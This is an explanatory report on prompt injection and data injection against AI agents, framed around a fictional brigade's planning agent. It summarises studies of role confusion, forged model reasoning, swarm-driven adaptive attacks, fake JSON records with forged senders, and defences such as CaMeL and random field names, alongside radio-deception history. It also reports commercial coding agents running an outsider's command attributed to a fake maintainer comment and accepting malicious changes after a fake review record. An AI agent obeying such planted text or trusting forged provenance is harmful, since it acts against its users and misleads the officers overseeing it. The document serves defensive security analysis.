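Ye and colleagues first tried the probe on a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. With the correct labels, the chain-of-thought reading averaged 85% for the model's reasoning and 3% for the user's words. When they removed every label, the reading for the reasoning fell only to 83%. When they labelled the whole conversation as user text, the reading for the reasoning was still 85%, and its Userness was only 2%.

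Ye and colleagues next tested gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron-3 and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They took 200 real conversations and put the user's words inside tool labels, as happens when an attacker hides a command in a web page. The words still had an average Userness of 76% to 88%, depending on the model, and the reading for the tool role never passed 20%, whereas a model that relied on the labels should have represented the words as tool output.

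Ye and colleagues tested whether this confusion makes attacks work by hiding a command in web pages that an agent had to summarise. The command, which told the agent to send a private file to an outside server, stayed the same while the text around it varied across 212 versions. Some included a statement that the user had written what followed, and others imitated the formatting of a chat. The researchers measured the Userness of the command alone and grouped 1,000 attempts by that measurement. The success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest Userness to 70% in the group with the highest.

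A plain claim about the source was very effective. Only 24% of the versions included a statement that the user was speaking, but they made up all of the top 5% by Userness. The rise from 2% to 70% in how often the agent obeyed doesn't prove that Userness was the cause, since the versions differed in other ways. But the pattern held among versions with the same claimed source, which makes a coincidence less likely.

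Another experiment comes closer to showing a cause. Ye and colleagues wrote false reasoning in the style of the target model and added it to harmful requests, so that the model would mistake it for its own conclusions. Across gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, o4-mini and three sizes of GPT-5, the attack succeeded 61% of the time on average. When another model rewrote the false reasoning to make the same argument in a different style, the rate fell to 10%. Absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked about as well as plausible ones.

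The agents resisted most ordinary attacks. When Ye and colleagues planted a plain command in a web page without false reasoning, it succeeded at most 2% of the time on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where it succeeded 26% of the time. With the false reasoning, success rose to between 56% and 70%. Ye and colleagues think the models had learned to recognise common attacks, such as requests to send away files of passwords, but not to reliably recognise where the text came from. Such a defence would fail against an attack that looked unfamiliar.

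*When Context Gets Root* (2026) attributes more influence to the label. Developers train models to obey higher-ranked roles, and ordinary training conversations reinforce this because the model nearly always does what the system message says. A false label from the harness itself would therefore be very useful to an attacker. Both accounts can be right if labels have some influence but a text's style often has more.

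Ye and colleagues found that the further a token was from the start of the context, the less the model represented it as system text, and adding system labels made no difference. They probed models with roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters and left larger ones to future work. If larger models behave the same way and a brigade gives its agent 40 pages of standing instructions, the last page may carry less weight than the first.

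It's harder to say how a model would represent military traffic. Army messages usually begin by stating who sent them, and in the web-page experiment such a statement was enough to shift the model's reading. The enemy colonel's order to dig in at the ford is also a direct command. But the probes measured resemblance to people chatting with an assistant, and an operations order in numbered paragraphs may not resemble that. If it doesn't, a model might be less likely both to obey the intercept and to treat the division's order as an instruction. No published experiment has measured either effect.

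### How well the ranking holds in late 2026

Attacks written by people have become much less effective against the newest models. In the public competition described earlier, success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that, by autumn 2026, attacks reused from that competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. They conclude that human testing may soon stop finding weaknesses. The low success rates are the best evidence that developers are solving the problem, but the reused attacks were written for other models, and their writers had no chance to adapt them.

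Kurakin and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, then tested whether these models follow the ranking or only recognise harmful requests. They built 100 scenarios in which the attacker wants something unrelated to the user's task but not obviously harmful. In one, the user asks the agent to book a tutoring session, and the booking tool's reply contains an instruction to record a blood pressure reading. A model that gives tool results no authority should ignore this instruction, even though a model that refuses only dangerous requests would have no reason to.

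The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents in eight teams. Each agent proposed a text, revised it after seeing how the target responded, and shared notes and its best attempts with the others. Together they could query the target up to 320 times per scenario. An attack counted as successful only if the target called the right tool with almost exactly the right details. The table shows the share of scenarios in which every attempt failed when the agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest attacker tested.

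| Target model | Resisted 150 queries | Resisted all 320 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon is clearly more robust than the others, but the attackers broke 13 of its 100 scenarios within 150 queries and 34 within 320. There is no sign in those two figures that they had run out of successful attacks. With only 100 scenarios, the 66% left unbroken after 320 queries has a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

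The result also depends on which model runs the attack. When three weaker Gemini models ran it, Gemini 4 Argon resisted all 100 scenarios for 150 queries. A developer who tested it only against those models might have concluded it was immune. Kurakin and colleagues found that the strongest attacker was better at making its tool call look necessary for the user's task. Much the same approach had defeated spotlighting a year earlier.

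These tests excluded the safety classifiers and other defences that Google runs outside its Gemini models, so they measure the models alone. In a smaller test on 80 AgentDojo cases, Gemini 3.6 Flash kept its outside defences and faced a weaker attacker with 25 queries per case. Six attacks succeeded. This test used a different model, attacker and tasks from those in the table for Gemini 4 Argon, so comparing the two results can't show how much the outside defences contribute.

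An enemy attacking the brigade wouldn't normally see how the agent responded to each message, so it would struggle to make 320 informed attempts. But if the agent used Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 or DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which have open weights that anyone can download and run, the enemy could rehearse on its own copy and send only the texts that worked.

The harmless goals may also be closer to the military problem than the stolen files and passwords in most benchmarks. The brigade's agent routinely moves symbols on a map and sends requests to other staff sections. Moving one symbol two kilometres north isn't suspicious, and whether it does harm depends on where the vehicles really are. A model that resists attacks by recognising dangerous requests would therefore find few signs of an attack in the request itself.

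## Why can a military agent not treat all incoming messages as data?

The rule that text fetched with a tool has no authority of its own works for an email assistant because its user is at the keyboard. The fictional brigade's planning agent also has to serve a division staff in another town. The division's orders, and later changes to them, reach brigade headquarters through the same message systems as reports, requests and intercepts.

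### Orders and reports in the same traffic

Armed forces write many messages in fixed formats, but a format's name is a poor guide to whether a message contains an order. Army Study Guide's *Report and Message Formats*, an unofficial list of US Army formats, includes a "reconnaissance scheduling report" that staff can use to propose missions, change approved schedules, or announce that a unit intends to fly. If a harness treated every "report" as data, the agent would not act on the schedule changes.

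The Army Study Guide lists three message formats for scatterable minefields. Units use SCATMINREQ to request authority to plan a minefield, SCATMINWARN to request authority to carry out the plan, and SCATMINREC to record a minefield that troops have laid. An agent that confused the last two would treat a request for permission as a record of an existing minefield. Even a track report can do more than provide information, since the Army Study Guide says that units also use it to drop a track, which removes an object from the recipients' maps.

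The US Joint Chiefs of Staff (2012) treat managing written message formats and tactical data links as one task, and the links carry a similar mixture. The best-known link is Link 16, an encrypted radio network through which aircraft, ships and ground units exchange data. More than 60 countries have adopted it or are adopting it, according to MITRE's *Link 16 Interoperability* (2024). Each kind of message has a number, and the numbers below come from the catalogue in the Air Land Sea Application Center's *Introduction to Tactical Digital Information Link J and Quick Reference Guide* (2000), a manual for all the US services.

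| Message | Contents | Order or report? |
|---|---|---|
| J3.2 | Track of an aircraft | Report |
| J13.2 | Condition of an aircraft and its systems | Report |
| J9.0 | Command | Order |
| J12.0 | Mission assignment | Order |
| J12.4 | Change of controlling unit | Changes who may give orders |
| J28.2 | Free text, among other uses | Either |

The numbers help, because an ordinary program can separate a J12.0 from a J3.2 without a language model. Link 16 also divides its traffic into groups by function, such as surveillance and air control, but some groups carry both data and orders. Electronic warfare units exchange both in the same group, and the mission management group carries commands alongside status reports. Most US Navy command units take part in nearly all the groups anyway, according to the training text *Link-16 Data Exchange*.

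Free text is harder to sort. ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Air Control Communication* (2024), a manual from the same centre under its present name, lets controllers use a J28.2 message to give a crew its target, and crews can use the same message type for their reports. Controllers also use it for "WORDS", numbered updates for everyone in an area. One example combines a new threat direction, a raised warning level and a new rule on when crews may fire. Only the last is an order, so one label wouldn't fit the whole message. Controllers also draw on crews' reports when they write WORDS, so a pilot's mistaken report could come back to the force as part of an order.

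In spoken calls, a single word can distinguish an order from a report. "BOLT 1, JAM ELEVEN" orders the aircraft BOLT 1 to jam the radar of a missile system. "BOLT 1, CANYON ELEVEN" is BOLT 1's report that it is jamming the radar. The call sign belongs to the recipient in the order and to the speaker in the report, so the order doesn't identify who gave it. When one crew relays another's call, ALSSA tells it to leave out its own call sign. Pilots can often work out the missing information from the frequency, the voice and the morning's briefing. An agent reading a transcript would have only what the harness had recorded. No public account describes a language model that reads Link 16 or transcripts of such calls, so the consequences for an agent are an inference.

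### Three policies

The developer of the brigade's agent could mark all incoming traffic as data, have the agent obey whatever arrives on a particular channel, or let the model judge each message.

Marking every incoming message as data protects the agent from hostile text on any channel, but it also stops the agent from following genuine orders. If the division moves the river crossing from noon to ten o'clock, an agent that strictly treats messages as data can usefully report the new order, but it keeps planning for noon until an officer steps in. OpenAI's rules allow a developer to delegate authority to the division's orders, but the agent would then obey whatever arrives on the division's channel.

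If an agent obeys every message on a channel, anyone who can write to that channel can command it. Encryption limits who can write, but it doesn't distinguish those who may give orders from those who may not. Two units on Link 16 need the same keys to read each other's messages, and all the units with those keys may be friendly, but few have the right to direct the brigade. The Air Land Sea Application Center's guide separates command units, which can direct others, from units with little or no ability to do so, and assigns them different address ranges. A harness could infer more from such an address than from an email account. But command units send tracks as well as assignments, so the address doesn't show whether a given message is an order.

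It also does not settle whom the order is for. ALSSA advises controllers to send taskings over Link 16 even when the tasked aircraft can't receive them, so that the rest of the force stays informed. An agent on that network would read a commander's genuine orders to others, which it should not carry out.

Letting the model judge is the most flexible policy. A good model might notice that the annex to an order quotes an enemy colonel, or that a tasking is meant for another unit. But it has to decide largely from the wording, which an attacker chooses. In the experiments by Ye and colleagues described earlier, a plain statement that the user was speaking was enough to change how a model read a web page.

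Freestone gives a reason to expect this from how language works. Sentences and meanings do not correspond one to one, so listeners use context outside the message to work out which meaning is intended. Freestone also treats informing as a delayed form of commanding, since a speaker who changes what someone believes usually hopes to change what they do. For example, "The northern bridge is down" contains no instruction, but a brigade may divert to the ford because of it, whether an engineer or the enemy sent it.

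A second model could check the first one's judgment, but the same hostile text might manipulate both. In *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) accept that some security decisions are too complex for fixed rules and need a model. They propose showing that model only a short, structured description of the proposed change and asking it one narrow question. In the brigade, the checking model might see that the crossing time would move from noon to ten and that the sender is the division. This removes most of the attacker's wording, though the checker still relies on the harness to identify the sender. Xiang and colleagues argue for this design but don't report a test of it.

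### What a rank or a secrecy marking leaves out

Authority can depend on the subject of an instruction as well as on its sender, as with the engineer's closure of the bridge. ALSSA, for example, lists separate authorities to commit aircraft, to identify targets and to engage them, so a controller could hold one without the others.

A fixed ranking fails even if authority varies only by area. Suppose flight *N* commands the northern air sector and flight *S* the southern one. The agent needs rank(*N*) > rank(*S*) for instructions about the north and rank(*S*) > rank(*N*) for instructions about the south. No single ranking satisfies both, however many levels it has.

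A developer could keep a separate ranking for each sector, but the rankings would change during the day. Under ALSSA's procedure for handing over a sector, or "lane", the outgoing commander first calls the relieving aircraft forward. They may then enter the lane but don't yet command it. Command passes only when the outgoing commander says "you have the lane" and the newcomer confirms. Until then, two friendly flights are in the same place on the same frequency, and the new one has no right to direct the other.

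The harness would have to track these handovers to keep its labels correct, but they are announced in the same traffic it has to label. The same applies to a J12.4 message, which changes the controlling unit. A forged handover could therefore do more damage than a forged order, because it would lend authority to every order that followed. This is an inference from the procedures, as no public test has used a forged handover on an agent.

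The secrecy labels that a headquarters already puts on its documents do not show whose instructions an agent should follow. A marking such as Secret only limits who may read a text. The enemy colonel's intercepted order may be among the most secret texts in the building, because its disclosure would show the enemy that someone is listening. A genuine request for fuel trucks may carry no marking at all. If the harness ranked texts by secrecy, it would place the colonel's order above the supply officer's request.

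Xiang and colleagues give an example of software that labels information as public, internal or confidential, with a rule against moving it from a higher level to a lower one. That rule prevents leaks, but stopping a confidential document from steering the agent would take a separate rule about what the document may influence.

### What happens when outside instructions are useful

Most benchmarks can't show the downside of ignoring every outside instruction, because the agent seldom needs one to complete their tasks. In AgentDojo, only 6 of 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) has 60 tasks that all require this. They cover shopping, daily life and managing code on GitHub, and take about seven steps on average.

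Each task includes at least one helpful instruction in third-party data. For example, a shop may tell the agent to verify the account with a code the shop has just emailed. In another scenario, the user mentions an email from John about a code repository and asks the agent to follow his instructions. An officer who told the brigade's agent to carry out the division's latest order would be making a similar request.

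Li and colleagues paired the tasks with 28 attackers' goals to make 560 test cases. They put the hostile text only where an outsider could plausibly write, such as an advertisement on a web page. The main attack simply presents itself as an important message. These are the results for GPT-4o:

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
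| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| PromptGuard2 (filter) | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| ProtectAI (filter) | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Spotlighting with delimiters did not make GPT-4o ignore the helpful instructions. It completed 33 of the 60 tasks with spotlighting and 32 without. It also carried out more than a quarter of the attacks. Marking all traffic as data therefore seems to stop an agent from following genuine orders only if something enforces the rule. When the rule is just a sentence in the system prompt, the model may still decide case by case which instructions to follow. Some models do this better than others. With spotlighting, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's attack success rate fell from 11.9% to 3.8% and it completed one fewer task out of 60, but Llama 3.3 70B's attack success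 rate rose from 11.9% to 14.9%.

The filters are separate programs that look for planted instructions in tool results. ProtectAI and PIGuard could not tell helpful instructions from hostile ones, and blocked nearly all useful work along with the attacks. PromptGuard2 let the helpful instructions through, but when it detected an attack, it threw away the entire tool result. An enemy could exploit this against a headquarters. If the division attached an intercept to its order and the intercept set off the filter, the agent would lose the order too.

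CaMeL turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent reads any outside text. Every task in AgentDyn requires a change of plan, so CaMeL had almost no chance of completing one, and its score of zero doesn't mean it would fail at routine staff work. How many tasks it would fail in a headquarters depends on how often incoming messages have to change the plan, and nobody has published that figure for military work. Xiang and colleagues also consider fixed plans too brittle, since even a missing piece of software can break one, but their paper shares an author with AgentDyn, so the two aren't fully independent.

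Two other defences fell between these extremes. DRIFT makes a plan at the start and uses a model to decide whether later changes are acceptable. With GPT-4o, it completed 30.0% of the tasks when there was no attack, and attacks succeeded 0.8% of the time. Meta SecAlign completed 55.0%, and attacks succeeded 9.0% of the time. Li and colleagues consider Meta SecAlign the more practical choice, although the adaptive attacks described earlier nearly always succeeded against it.

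Newer models did much better without any added defence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 70.7% of its tasks under attack, and the standard attack succeeded in only 0.9% of cases. When Li and colleagues wrote attacks to suit each scenario, the success rate rose to 3.0%. They acknowledge that their attacks are weak against recent models. The results still suggest that a strong model can often distinguish a shop's request for a code from a crude command in an advertisement. The problem would be harder in a headquarters, because a forged order would arrive in the same place as a real one and call for the same kind of action.

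### Could an officer relay every order?

The agent could treat all traffic as data while an officer reads the orders and gives it the ones to follow. The officer's words would have a user's authority, which existing models already recognise, so no new labels would be needed. This arrangement is hard to fault for a decision such as crossing the river, on which a staff may spend hours. Freestone would go further and keep agents away from tasks that need a high level of trust or autonomous decisions. Agents would be left to summarise, translate and answer queries, and an agent that only summarises never has to obey what it reads.

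Relaying orders through an officer takes time, and delays grow fastest when the headquarters is busiest. Suppose 20 messages an hour contain an order or a change to one, and an officer needs two minutes to check each and pass it on. That takes 40 minutes of every hour. If the fighting intensifies and 40 arrive each hour, the officer can handle only 30, and the backlog grows by ten an hour. After three hours, a new order waits an hour, by which time the division could have cancelled it. More officers would shorten the queue, but the brigade presumably bought the agent to save their time.

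AgentDyn offers a little evidence on this point. Its agents often stopped to ask the user for confirmation, which lowered the number of completed tasks so much that Li and colleagues told them to carry on without asking. Li and colleagues don't report how many fewer tasks were completed. The test also had no user to answer, so it resembles a case where the officer is absent and doesn't show the effect of a slow reply.

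Armed forces already adjust the amount of checking to the time available. ALSSA lists three ways for a crew to confirm a tasking. The quickest is to reply digitally that it will comply. A slower way is to repeat the type of task and the location aloud, and the slowest adds the coordinates, the elevation and any remarks. A brigade could also use different levels of checking when relaying orders to its agent. An officer would personally pass on any order that moves troops or changes what the agent may do, while the agent handled routine changes within limits the officer had set. Xiang and colleagues would bring in a person mainly where an instruction is ambiguous because, they argue, even a perfect model can't work out an intention nobody has told it.

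Hostile text can influence the agent under either arrangement. If the officer relays a genuine order to cross by the best available bridge, a false report about the bridges can still determine where the brigade goes. The officer also sees the same message as the agent and may have no better way to check who wrote it. Xiang and colleagues observe that people often follow repair instructions they find online without verifying them. An officer who relays a forged order without verifying it gives it a user's authority, which the enemy could not have obtained by sending the order to the agent as data.

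## What happens when an enemy imitates a friendly message?

An enemy can try to get the brigade to act on a forged message by posing as a friendly station on the radio. Armies have long-established procedures against this. The enemy can also send a message that reaches the agent with an accurate label but is worded so that the model mistakes part of it for a separate message from someone else. Radio procedures don't protect against this, because the imitation takes effect after the message arrives.

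### Posing as a friendly station

US doctrine uses the term "imitative deception" for imitating the other side's radio traffic. The U.S. Army's *Electromagnetic Warfare Techniques* (2023) describes US forces entering an enemy's radio net, using its call signs and procedures, and giving its commanders instructions that benefit the US side. The enemy unit may then go to the wrong place, strike the wrong target or delay an attack. In a similar example, a transmitter imitates air traffic control and misdirects a pilot. The manual also says adversaries can be expected to enter US networks deceptively. The U.S. Army's *Techniques for Tactical Radio Operations* (2020) warns that an enemy could insert false information or run dummy networks through US satellites.

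The usual defence is authentication, in which a station proves that it belongs to the net. In the challenge-and-reply method, both stations hold the same secret table of letters. The station that receives a call reads out two letters, and the caller must answer with the letter the table gives for that pair. In an example from the training text *Operating Through Radio Jamming and Deception*, the challenge "Charlie, X-ray" requires the reply "India". The called station challenges first because an enemy could otherwise call stations on the net, challenge them and collect the answers.

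An enemy without the table can only guess. If all 26 letters are equally likely, a guess succeeds about 4% of the time, and a wrong answer exposes the caller. Overhearing one exchange helps little, since 26 letters make 676 ordered pairs and the next challenge will probably use a different one. The method needs a two-way conversation, so when the receiving station has to keep radio silence, the sender includes an unused code from a list that both stations hold.

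A correct reply shows that the caller has the authentication table, but not that the caller is authorized to give the order or that the caller's report is true.

Modern military radios do much of this checking through encryption. The U.S. Army lists encryption keys and regular call sign and frequency changes alongside planned authentication. A U.S. government security control, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *SC-40(3) Imitative Or Manipulative Communications Deception*, calls for cryptography that makes a wireless signal's characteristics unpredictable to outsiders, so imitations are easier to identify and reject.

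The best-documented recent case comes from civilian radio. On 5 June 2023, stations in three Russian regions near Ukraine broadcast an emergency address in a voice resembling Vladimir Putin's, which The Moscow Times (2023) described as probably artificial. According to the newspaper, the speaker said that Ukrainian forces had attacked, told residents to evacuate and declared a full mobilisation. The regional authorities blamed hackers. RFE/RL's *Air War* reported that officials and state media quickly denounced the broadcast. Listeners couldn't challenge the speaker, so the correction had to reach them some other way. An agent couldn't have challenged the speaker either if it had been reading a transcript, which would have recorded the station and frequency accurately but given a false name for the speaker.

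There appears to be no equally well-documented recent case of an enemy without keys giving orders on a military net. The public accounts involve captured radios. SOFX's *Ukrainian Forces Ambush Russian Troops Using Captured Radio* (2024) describes a Ukrainian brigade's own video of an ambush. In Life.ru's *«Да там всё чисто»*, the commander of a Russian assault squad claims that his side spent several days luring Ukrainian soldiers into traps by posing as their commanders and comrades over a captured radio, whose memory still held a call log and contacts. Each account relies on one side's word, and a captured radio may give an enemy valid keys, which is a different problem from imitation without them.

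When an operator at the brigade authenticates a caller, the harness has to pass the result to the agent, perhaps as a field that reads "authenticated: yes". That field enters the context as text, next to whatever the caller said.

### A second message inside the first

In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when an attacker forges such a field. They call everything in the context except the system prompt and the user's request "agent data", and classify it as trusted or untrusted based only on its provenance. Trusted data is what the tool or agent generates by its own logic, such as an email's sender, a web address or the name of the tool that ran. Untrusted data is what an attacker can control, directly or indirectly, such as the email's subject and body.

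In data injection, an attacker writes untrusted data that the model takes for trusted data. Choi and colleagues express the difference from ordinary instruction injection in two formulas. Let *I* be the instructions, *D_T* the trusted data, *D_U* the untrusted data and *D_A* the attacker's text. The symbol ‖ means that one text contains or adjoins another, and ≈ means that the model's output is almost the same. A successful instruction injection satisfies

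LLM(*I*, (*D_T*, *D_U* ‖ *D_A*)) ≈ LLM(*I* ‖ *D_A*, (*D_T*, *D_U*)).

On the left, the attacker's text is where the attacker put it, in the untrusted data. The right side shows that the model responds almost as if the text were among its instructions. For a successful data injection, the formula is

LLM(*I*, (*D_T*, *D_U* ‖ *D_A*)) ≈ LLM(*I*, (*D_T* ‖ *D_A*, *D_U*)).

When an enemy imitates a friendly message, the model responds as if the attacker's text were trusted data. The instructions stay the same, so the agent continues doing what the user asked, but with false information.

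### Why the punctuation need not be right

Tools usually return results to a model in a structured format such as JSON, which puts names and values in quotation marks and encloses each record in braces. These separators show where the sender's name ends and the message body begins.

Attackers have exploited separators in ordinary software for decades. For example, an attacker types a quotation mark into a web form so that a database treats the rest of the text as a command. The standard remedy is escaping, in which the software puts a backslash before each quotation mark in the incoming text so that the parser (the program that reads the format) treats the mark as an ordinary character. A parser follows exact rules, so an attack fails if the separator is slightly wrong.

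A language model has no such rules. It learned what records look like from many examples and interprets new text by probability. An escaped quotation mark still looks much like an ordinary one, so the model may read a new record where the parser would find only more of the body. This resembles the role confusion described earlier, in which models inferred who was speaking from the style of a text.

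Choi and colleagues tested how closely a forgery had to match the real format to succeed. With GPT-5.2, forgeries using escaped quotation marks succeeded 41.8% of the time, compared with 43.3% for curly quotation marks and 38.8% for dollar signs in place of quotation marks. The forgery's overall structure mattered more. Across six models, a complete fake record succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of cases, but loose fields that didn't form a record succeeded in only 11.8% to 20.0%.

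### How often the forgeries worked

These figures come from a test of 157 cases in which models without tools answered questions such as who had written the first comment or how many events a calendar held. The JSON cases covered emails, calendars, shared files, paper reviews and discussions among programmers. The web cases listed the buttons and text on a page, each with an identifier that an agent would use to click on it. An attack succeeded if the model's answer contained the attacker's data.

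| Model | JSON | Web page data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 40.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 93.3% |

The web attacks had an advantage because real web agents don't escape these separators and the attacker could copy them exactly. With so few cases, small differences between models mean little. The models are also about a year old, and newer ones may do better.

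Choi and colleagues also attacked commercial products. In one test, a user asked a programming agent to apply the fix that a project's maintainer had recommended in an online discussion. An outsider had posted a comment containing a fake second comment from a maintainer. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI all attributed the outsider's command to the maintainer and ran it. These products ask for approval before running a command, but Claude Code's request wrongly described the command as the maintainer's suggestion.

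Another forgery imitated the record of an earlier tool call. The user had asked the agents to review a code change and accept it if it looked good. The change's description included a fake record of the review, showing harmless code, and the agents accepted the real, malicious change without looking at it. In simpler tests, ChatGPT and Claude named the wrong person when a user asked who had sent an email. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have acknowledged the problems Choi and colleagues reported.

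### A false position report

The brigade's agent could make the same mistake with a position report. The headquarters might have an inbox for local officials, one of whom works for the enemy. He writes under his own name, and the harness correctly records the town hall as the sender. Part of his message looks like a separate message in which the brigade's reconnaissance troop reports enemy tanks at the northern bridge. An officer then asks the agent to update the map with the troop's latest sightings. The agent puts tanks at the bridge, and the staff start considering the ford, where the enemy colonel's battalion is waiting.

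The forged part contains a sender, a time, a place and a number of vehicles, as a real report would. It contains no instructions, so a filter that searches for planted ones would not catch it. A model that checks the agent's actions against the officer's request would not flag the map update, because the officer asked for it. The agent might also repeat the false sender when explaining the change to the officer.

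These results apply to a headquarters only by inference, because the tests used civilian formats and nobody has published a comparable test on military messages. Some military data should be safer because ordinary software can process it without a model. Such software can read the numbered fields of a Link 16 track and move the symbol, and an exact parser would not mistake a remark for a track. The danger lies in free text and in any structured message that the harness passes to a model as text.

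The attacker also has to know roughly how the harness lays out its data. Choi and colleagues recovered the formats of commercial agents by reading published source code, watching the agents' output, reverse-engineering programs and tricking models into revealing what they had received. A headquarters gives outsiders fewer opportunities to do this, unless it uses a commercial product that the enemy can also buy. But the tests with wrong punctuation suggest that an enemy who knew only the general layout could still succeed fairly often.

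### What stopped the forgeries

Choi and colleagues tested defences by adding 108 data injection attacks to the AgentDojo benchmark and running them against agents built on GPT-5.2. They also ran the benchmark's 935 instruction injection attacks, which succeeded at most 0.7% of the time whatever the defence. The table gives the results for data injection.

| Defence | How it works | Attack success rate |
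|---|---|---|
| None added | Relies on the model's own training | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Searches incoming text for planted instructions | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | A second model compares actions with the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Plans first, then has separate agents carry out the steps | 40.7% |
| Random field names | Adds an unpredictable code to each field's name | 28.7% |
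| CaMeL, no policy | A model without tools reads the untrusted text | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal | Also applies rules to labelled data | 23.1% |
| Progent | Restricts the agent's actions and their details | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict | Also tracks the indirect influence of labelled data | 0.0% |

The added defences explain little of the low rate for instruction injection, since these attacks succeeded against GPT-5.2 only 0.2% of the time without any of them. The low rate also doesn't show that instruction injection is solved, because the benchmark's attacks don't adapt to the target. The comparison does show that a model can resist familiar planted instructions almost perfectly and still accept a forged sender about half the time.

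Prompt Guard detected 326 of the 935 instruction attacks and none of the 108 forgeries. AlignmentCheck let 94 of the forgeries through and referred the other 14 to a person, but gave the right reason for only one. An officer who received one of the other 13 warnings would have looked for the wrong fault, found nothing and perhaps approved the action.

Of the defences that made a real difference, random field names need the fewest resources. The harness adds six random characters to the name of every field, so "sender" might become "sender_f7x9k2", and tells the model to trust only fields with the right ending. If the characters are lower-case letters and digits, there are 36^6, or about 2.2 billion, possibilities. In the test of models on their own, this cut the attack success rate on JSON data to between 0% and 3.0%. The rate stayed that low even when the attacker had the right characters,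 so secrecy can't explain all of the protection. The added warning to the model may have helped. On web page data, however, a correct guess brought the success rate back to between 60% and 100%.

With full agents, 28.7% of attacks still got through. Most of the successful attacks added a false item to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as a payment among those the user wanted totalled. The agent counted the item even though its field names had the wrong ending. A similar request at the brigade would be an officer asking how many enemy tanks the day's reports mentioned.

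Choi and colleagues also tried removing quotation marks, brackets and similar characters from untrusted text. Forgeries then succeeded at most 3.0% of the time on JSON and 26.7% on web page data, but the models also lost characters that they needed to read web addresses and file names. Their accuracy on harmless JSON questions dropped from 81–85% to 68–72%. Models could similarly misread military text if its format uses the same characters to separate the parts of a grid reference or a list of units.

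Only the strict version of CaMeL stopped every forgery, but the agent using it completed 36.5% of harmless tasks, compared with 86.5% for the undefended agent. The normal version let attacks through because a programming error dropped the labels when the model without tools extracted a value. Progent and random field names reduced task completion much less, to 81.4% and 83.3%.

For the other defences, Choi and colleagues propose changes that they haven't tested. Developers already train models to separate instructions from data, and could also train them to separate trusted from untrusted data. They could train filters to recognise fake records. A model that checks an agent's actions could also check whether the agent has read its data correctly.

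Spotlighting was not among the defences tested, and its effect probably depends on which parts of a message the harness marks. If it marks only the body, a forged sender field inside the body is marked and the real one isn't, which gives the model a way to tell them apart. In the Google test described earlier, however, the markers went into the sender, subject and body, so a forged sender would look the same as a real one. An instruction hierarchy would help even less, because the real and forged fields both arrive in a tool result and have the same rank.

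ChatGPT Atlas resisted the web attack because it gives each button on a page a random identifier, so an attacker can't predict which one to forge. The brigade's harness could do the same for each incoming message and require the agent to cite the identifier whenever it moves a symbol. Ordinary software would then look up the sender and show it to the officer, without relying on the agent's account. If the agent cited the message with the forged sighting, the officer would see that it came from the town hall. The agent might still cite a genuine report from the reconnaissance troop by mistake, so the officer would need to see the original text as well as the sender's name.

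## What happens when a genuine ally's feed is compromised?

The official at the town hall had to make his false sighting look like someone else's report, but an enemy who controls an ally's radio or computer can send a false report from the ally's own system. The message is sent with valid keys and reaches the brigade through the usual gateway, so the harness labels it correctly and the agent names the right sender.

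The damage depends on the enemy's access. An enemy with read access can see what the ally knows, and one with write access can send messages in the ally's name. Germany had both in the Netherlands during the Second World War. For a Russian operation against Ukrainian military tablets that came to light in 2023, public evidence establishes only read access.

### Captured radios

The Special Operations Executive (SOE), a British organisation that supported resistance movements in occupied countries, began parachuting agents into the Netherlands in 1941. Lashmar and Staerck (1998), in *Spy fiasco cost Britain 50 agents*, used newly released British records to describe what followed. The Germans captured a radio operator, Hubert Lauwers, in early March 1942 and forced him to transmit to London. They then captured the agents London sent to join him, and by April 1943 they controlled 18 radio channels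 to London. The Germans called the operation Englandspiel, the England Game, or North Pole.

SOE guarded against this by having its operators put a security check, usually a deliberate mistake, into their messages. Leaving it out warned London that the enemy had caught them. The code showed that a message came from an SOE radio, and the check was supposed to show that the operator was sending it freely. Lauwers said his instructions were to garble every 16th letter, according to *Operation North Pole*, Time's review of a book by H. J. Giskes, the German officer who ran the operation. On 15 March, Lauwers sent the Germans' text on his radio from a German police headquarters near The Hague, while they stood ready to jam the signal if he strayed from it. He left out the mistakes and trusted London to notice.

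London told him to receive another agent, who arrived on 27 March and was soon captured by the Germans. It also radioed one operator, "You ought to use your security checks," which revealed to the Germans that the checks existed. CIA's *Review SOE in France* describes SOE making the same mistake in France, where headquarters asked a captured operator why he had forgotten his check and told him to include it in future.

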